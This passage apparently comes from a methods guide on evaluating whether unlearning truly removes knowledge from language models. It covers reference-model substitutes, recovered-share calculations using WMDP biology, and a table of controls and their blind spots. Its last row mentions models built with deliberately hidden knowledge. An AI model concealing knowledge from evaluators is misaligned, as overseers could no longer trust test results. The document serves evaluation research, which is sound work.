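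Invented facts that no model has seen can replace the reference itself, as in Yang and Yeung's screen, but the screen needs enough of them to be able to reject a model. With four forgotten and four unseen facts, the eight results can be divided into two groups of four in only 70 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/70. The threshold was 1/400 after correction for testing 20 models at once, so the screen couldn't have rejected any model, however much of the forgotten material the model retained. Using sixteen unseen facts lowered the smallest possible p-value to 1/4,845, which is below the threshold.

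The substitute also fails when a model can infer the forgotten facts from what it keeps. On TOFU, the true reference predicted the forgotten answers far better than it could have predicted unseen answers, probably because the answers share a style. As a result, the screen rejected every unlearned model. If the facts are independent, a developer can instead use Deeb and Roger's split, retraining the model on some of the facts and testing it on the others.

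Failing all this, the developer can try a range of plausible reference scores. In the invented example, the lowest sensible value is 25%, from guessing. A pessimistic one is 46%, the score from always picking the longest option on WMDP biology. The recovered share is then

- with 25%: (60 − 25) / (72 − 25) = 74%
- with 46%: (60 − 46) / (72 − 46) = 54%

Most of the lost advantage returns under both assumptions, so the verdict doesn't depend on the missing model. If the unlearned model had ended at 45%, the returned share would be 43% under one assumption and below zero under the other. The developer would then need a real reference model to reach a verdict.

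### The controls and what they miss

The same logic applies to tests that change inputs, activations or written reasoning, although the controls differ.

| Side effect | Control | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| General damage from unlearning | Sham unlearning of another topic | Damage confined to subjects near the target |
| Damage near the target | Questions on neighbouring subjects | They may require the removed knowledge |
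| Cues or new knowledge from a recovery test | The same test on a reference model | Cues that help only the unlearned model |
| Trained avoidance of the topic | Rewording and unrelated fine-tuning | Avoidance that survives both |
| Unnatural replacement values | Several different replacements | All of them may be unnatural |
| Disturbance from editing activations | Random directions of equal size | Overlap with another function, such as refusal |
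| Compensation by other components | A second ablation with those components held fixed | Holding them fixed is itself unnatural |
| Disruption from an inserted reasoning step | A harmless step that the model wrote itself | Differences in how specific the two steps are |
| Luck in training | Several separately trained models | Pretraining is too costly to repeat |
| A test too weak to find anything | A model with deliberately hidden knowledge | Other ways of hiding it |
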